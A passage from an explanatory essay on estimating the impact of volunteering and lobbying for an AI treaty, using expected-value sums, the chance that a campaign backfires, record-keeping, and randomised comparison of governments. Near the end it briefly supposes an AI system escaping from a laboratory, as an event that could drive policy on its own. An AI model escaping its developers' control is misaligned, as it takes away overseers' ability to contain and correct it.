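In the middle column, the treaty would prevent 10,000 deaths. Raising its chances by 2 percentage points would prevent 200 deaths on average. One volunteer's share is one ten-thousandth of that, or 0.02 deaths, which means one death prevented for every 50 such volunteers. The high answer is 37,500 times the low one, although no single input differs by more than a factor of 50. Quoting only one of these answers therefore hides most of the uncertainty.

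The table also leaves out the possibility that the campaign does harm. Suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that it raises the treaty's chances by 2 percentage points and a 30 per cent chance that it lowers them by 3, perhaps by provoking opponents or demanding too much. The average rise is then only half a point, and the middle answer falls to 0.005. If harm and help are equally likely, the average becomes negative and the volunteer would do better not to take part.

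Experiments on messages to legislators could replace one of these guesses with a measurement, but only of how a message affects a vote. The calculation is more useful for comparing two ways of using the same 100 hours. If both would support the same treaty, the first two inputs cancel out, and the volunteer can focus on which activity is more likely to help get the treaty adopted.

### What a campaign could record now

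Organisers can make a later assessment much easier if they keep some records from the start:

- a dated statement of what they want each government to do, and what would count as failure
- each government's position before the campaign contacts it
- who met which official, on what date, and what reasons the official gave for any change
- their proposed wording, saved beside each official draft
- other events that could explain a change, including opponents' lobbying
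- the hours and money they spent, including on efforts that came to nothing

They could also ask a few outsiders to forecast what governments will do if the campaign never approaches them. Suppose a group plans to lobby 10 governments for compulsory incident reporting, and the forecasters give each a 20 per cent chance of supporting it within a year anyway. If five support it, the campaign looks effective, because five or more would support it without the campaign only about 3 per cent of the time if the forecasts were right and each government decided independently.

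But governments do not decide independently if they are all reacting to the same accident. The group could therefore randomly choose 10 of 20 similar governments to lobby first and record what the other 10 do. If four of the other 10 also announce support after an AI system escapes from a laboratory, the accident is probably the main reason for the support.
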